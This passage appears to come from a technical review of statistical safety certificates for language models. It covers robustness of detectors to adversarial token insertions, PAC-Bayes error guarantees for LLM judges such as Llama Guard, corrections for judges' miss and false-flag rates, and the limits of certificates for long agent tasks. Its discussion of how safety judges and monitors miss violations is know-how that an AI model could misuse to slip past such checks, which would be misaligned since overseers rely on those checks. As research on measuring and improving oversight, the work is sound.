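Chen and colleagues obtained better limits by inserting random tokens instead of blanks. When the attacker could change only a fixed region at the end of the prompt, a detector based on Llama-3-8B withstood 6.41 changes on average, whereas the paper's attacks add 20 tokens. The method could in principle also certify the model's answers, but Chen and colleagues expect that to be difficult without using more information about the network.

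### How often is the judge wrong?

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify language models used as judges. They claim that, with 95% confidence over the labelled examples, the judge is wrong on at most a stated share of prompt–answer pairs. The prompts come from a fixed distribution and the answers from a fixed model, and a judgement counts as wrong if it disagrees with the correct label.

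Lamb and colleagues start with an existing safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, and adapt it to new guidelines. They use the same examples for training and for the guarantee, so the guarantee weakens as the number of classifiers that training could produce grows. To limit that number, they train only a very small adjustment. In one example, the adjustment consists of a 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and a shared 16-bit scaling factor, or 80 bits in total. A separate scaling factor for each layer would raise this to 576 bits.

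Recording the code's length as well brings these totals to 91 and 592 bits. By the union bound, with 2⁹¹ possible judges and 10,000 labelled examples, the true error rate is at most 5.7 percentage points above the rate on the examples. With 2⁵⁹² judges, it is at most 14.4 points above. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, and in tests with five judges and four benchmarks, the shared factor always gave the best guarantee. With a separate test set of 10,000 labelled examples, the gap would be at most 1.2 points, but those examples could not also be used for training.

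A judge can have a low overall error rate and still miss every violation. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 1% of the time.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let m be the share of true violations that the judge misses, and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. The probability that it flags an answer is then

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

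Tests measure q, not p. Since the last term is never negative,

p ≤ q/(1 − m).

If 4,603 random tests produce no flagged answer, q is at most 0.1% with 99% confidence. If the judge misses 20% of violations, the limit on p rises to 0.125%. If the 20% is an estimate, based on the judge missing 20 of 100 known violations, the miss rate m could be as high as about 31% at 99% confidence. The limit on p is then 0.145%, and the confidence falls to 98% because either estimate could be wrong.

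The guarantee of Lamb and colleagues leads to a different correction. Every violation is either flagged or an error by the judge, so if the overall error rate is at most e,

p ≤ q + e.

With e = 5%, no number of clean tests can bring the limit on p below 5%. For rare failures, a guarantee on the miss rate m is much more useful.

Mistaken flags weaken the claims that a model is dangerous. In the worst case the judge misses nothing, which gives

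p ≥ (q − f)/(1 − f).

If a judge flags a model's answers to a prompt with probability 12%, BEAVER can certify the prompt as risky. But if the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers to that prompt, p, the probability of an unacceptable answer, may be as low as 7.4%, which is below the threshold.

These formulas need the judge's error rates on the answers that the tested model actually gives, because a judge that catches most violations in a set of known examples may still miss an unfamiliar kind completely. The correction is still needed despite two replies to concerns about judge error. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks rely on the same judges, so unreliable judges would make all benchmarking unreliable. Chaudhary and colleagues agree that certificates depend on the judge's accuracy, but treat better judges as a separate research problem and let users of Lumos replace the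 judge.

### Fifty certificates at once

A developer might obtain a certificate for each of 50 kinds of harm, each with 99% confidence. By the union bound, the probability that at least one certificate is wrong can be as high as 50 times 1%, so the confidence that all of them hold is only 50%. If the certificates come from independent samples, that confidence is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

To have 99% confidence in the whole set, the developer needs 99.98% confidence in each certificate. Showing that p ≤ 1% then takes only 848 failure-free tests per certificate, instead of 459.

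The 24% figure for Qwen3-4B needs the same correction. It comes from averaging ten upper limits on the probability of a safe answer, each of which has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The union bound therefore supports 75% confidence in the average, although Chaudhary and colleagues state 95%. Wadhwa and colleagues report 15 intervals for five models and three rules. By the same bound, the confidence that all 15 are correct is at least 25% for the 95% intervals and at least 85% for the 99% intervals.

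BEAVER's limits for single prompts are certain, so they need no correction when many prompts are tested. If a tester instead classified 300 prompts by random sampling at 99% confidence each, an average of up to three verdicts could be wrong.

### Real use, long tasks and new versions

The prompt distributions in these studies are artificial. BEAVER's privacy collection has 10,000 prompts, made from 50 requests, one persona and random selections from 20 sentences that press the model to comply. Ordinary users don't write prompts like these, and attackers aren't limited to them. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone who adopts a model should repeat the calculation with the prompts they expect it to receive.

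Some harms also have no complete formal definition. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that no program can decide in general whether code is secure, so every evaluation has to use an approximate rule that a program can check. Their rule is a set of 64 patterns for insecure C code, and code can pass all 64 and still be insecure. For manipulation or subtly bad advice, another language model or a group of people may have to judge the output, and their errors are harder to measure.

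Long outputs are hard to certify even when the rule is clear. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and ran BEAVER only on the short answers that followed. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the security check, but after 80 of these, the model had more than a 10% probability of giving a final answer that broke the rule. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. BEAVER's probability bounds are certain for each answer given its chain, but any conclusion about other chains is statistical.

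Certificates for conversations cover only a few turns. Chaudhary and colleagues use Lumos to express an earlier certificate. A program sends the model three related questions, and the conversation counts as a failure if the judge finds any answer harmful. In another version, the program picks a next question closer to the harmful goal if the model complied and further from it if the model refused.

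An agent's actions change what it reads next, so a failure rate for single actions on fixed test inputs doesn't apply to a long task. A tester can treat each complete task as one test. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as before, provided the tasks are independent and the environment behaves as it will in use. But if each task takes an hour, showing that at most one in a thousand fails requires 4,603 hours of runs without a failure. Tasks that could cause real damage have to run in a simulation, which then becomes part of the distribution D.

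Finally, a certificate applies to one version of the weights. Lamb and colleagues note that even the guarantee for a judge must be recalculated if the model the judge monitors changes, because the judge then sees different answers. A company that releases a new version every week needs 52 certificates a year, with 99.98% confidence in each to be 99% sure that they all hold. If its developers used earlier failures to improve the model, each new certificate also needs fresh test prompts.
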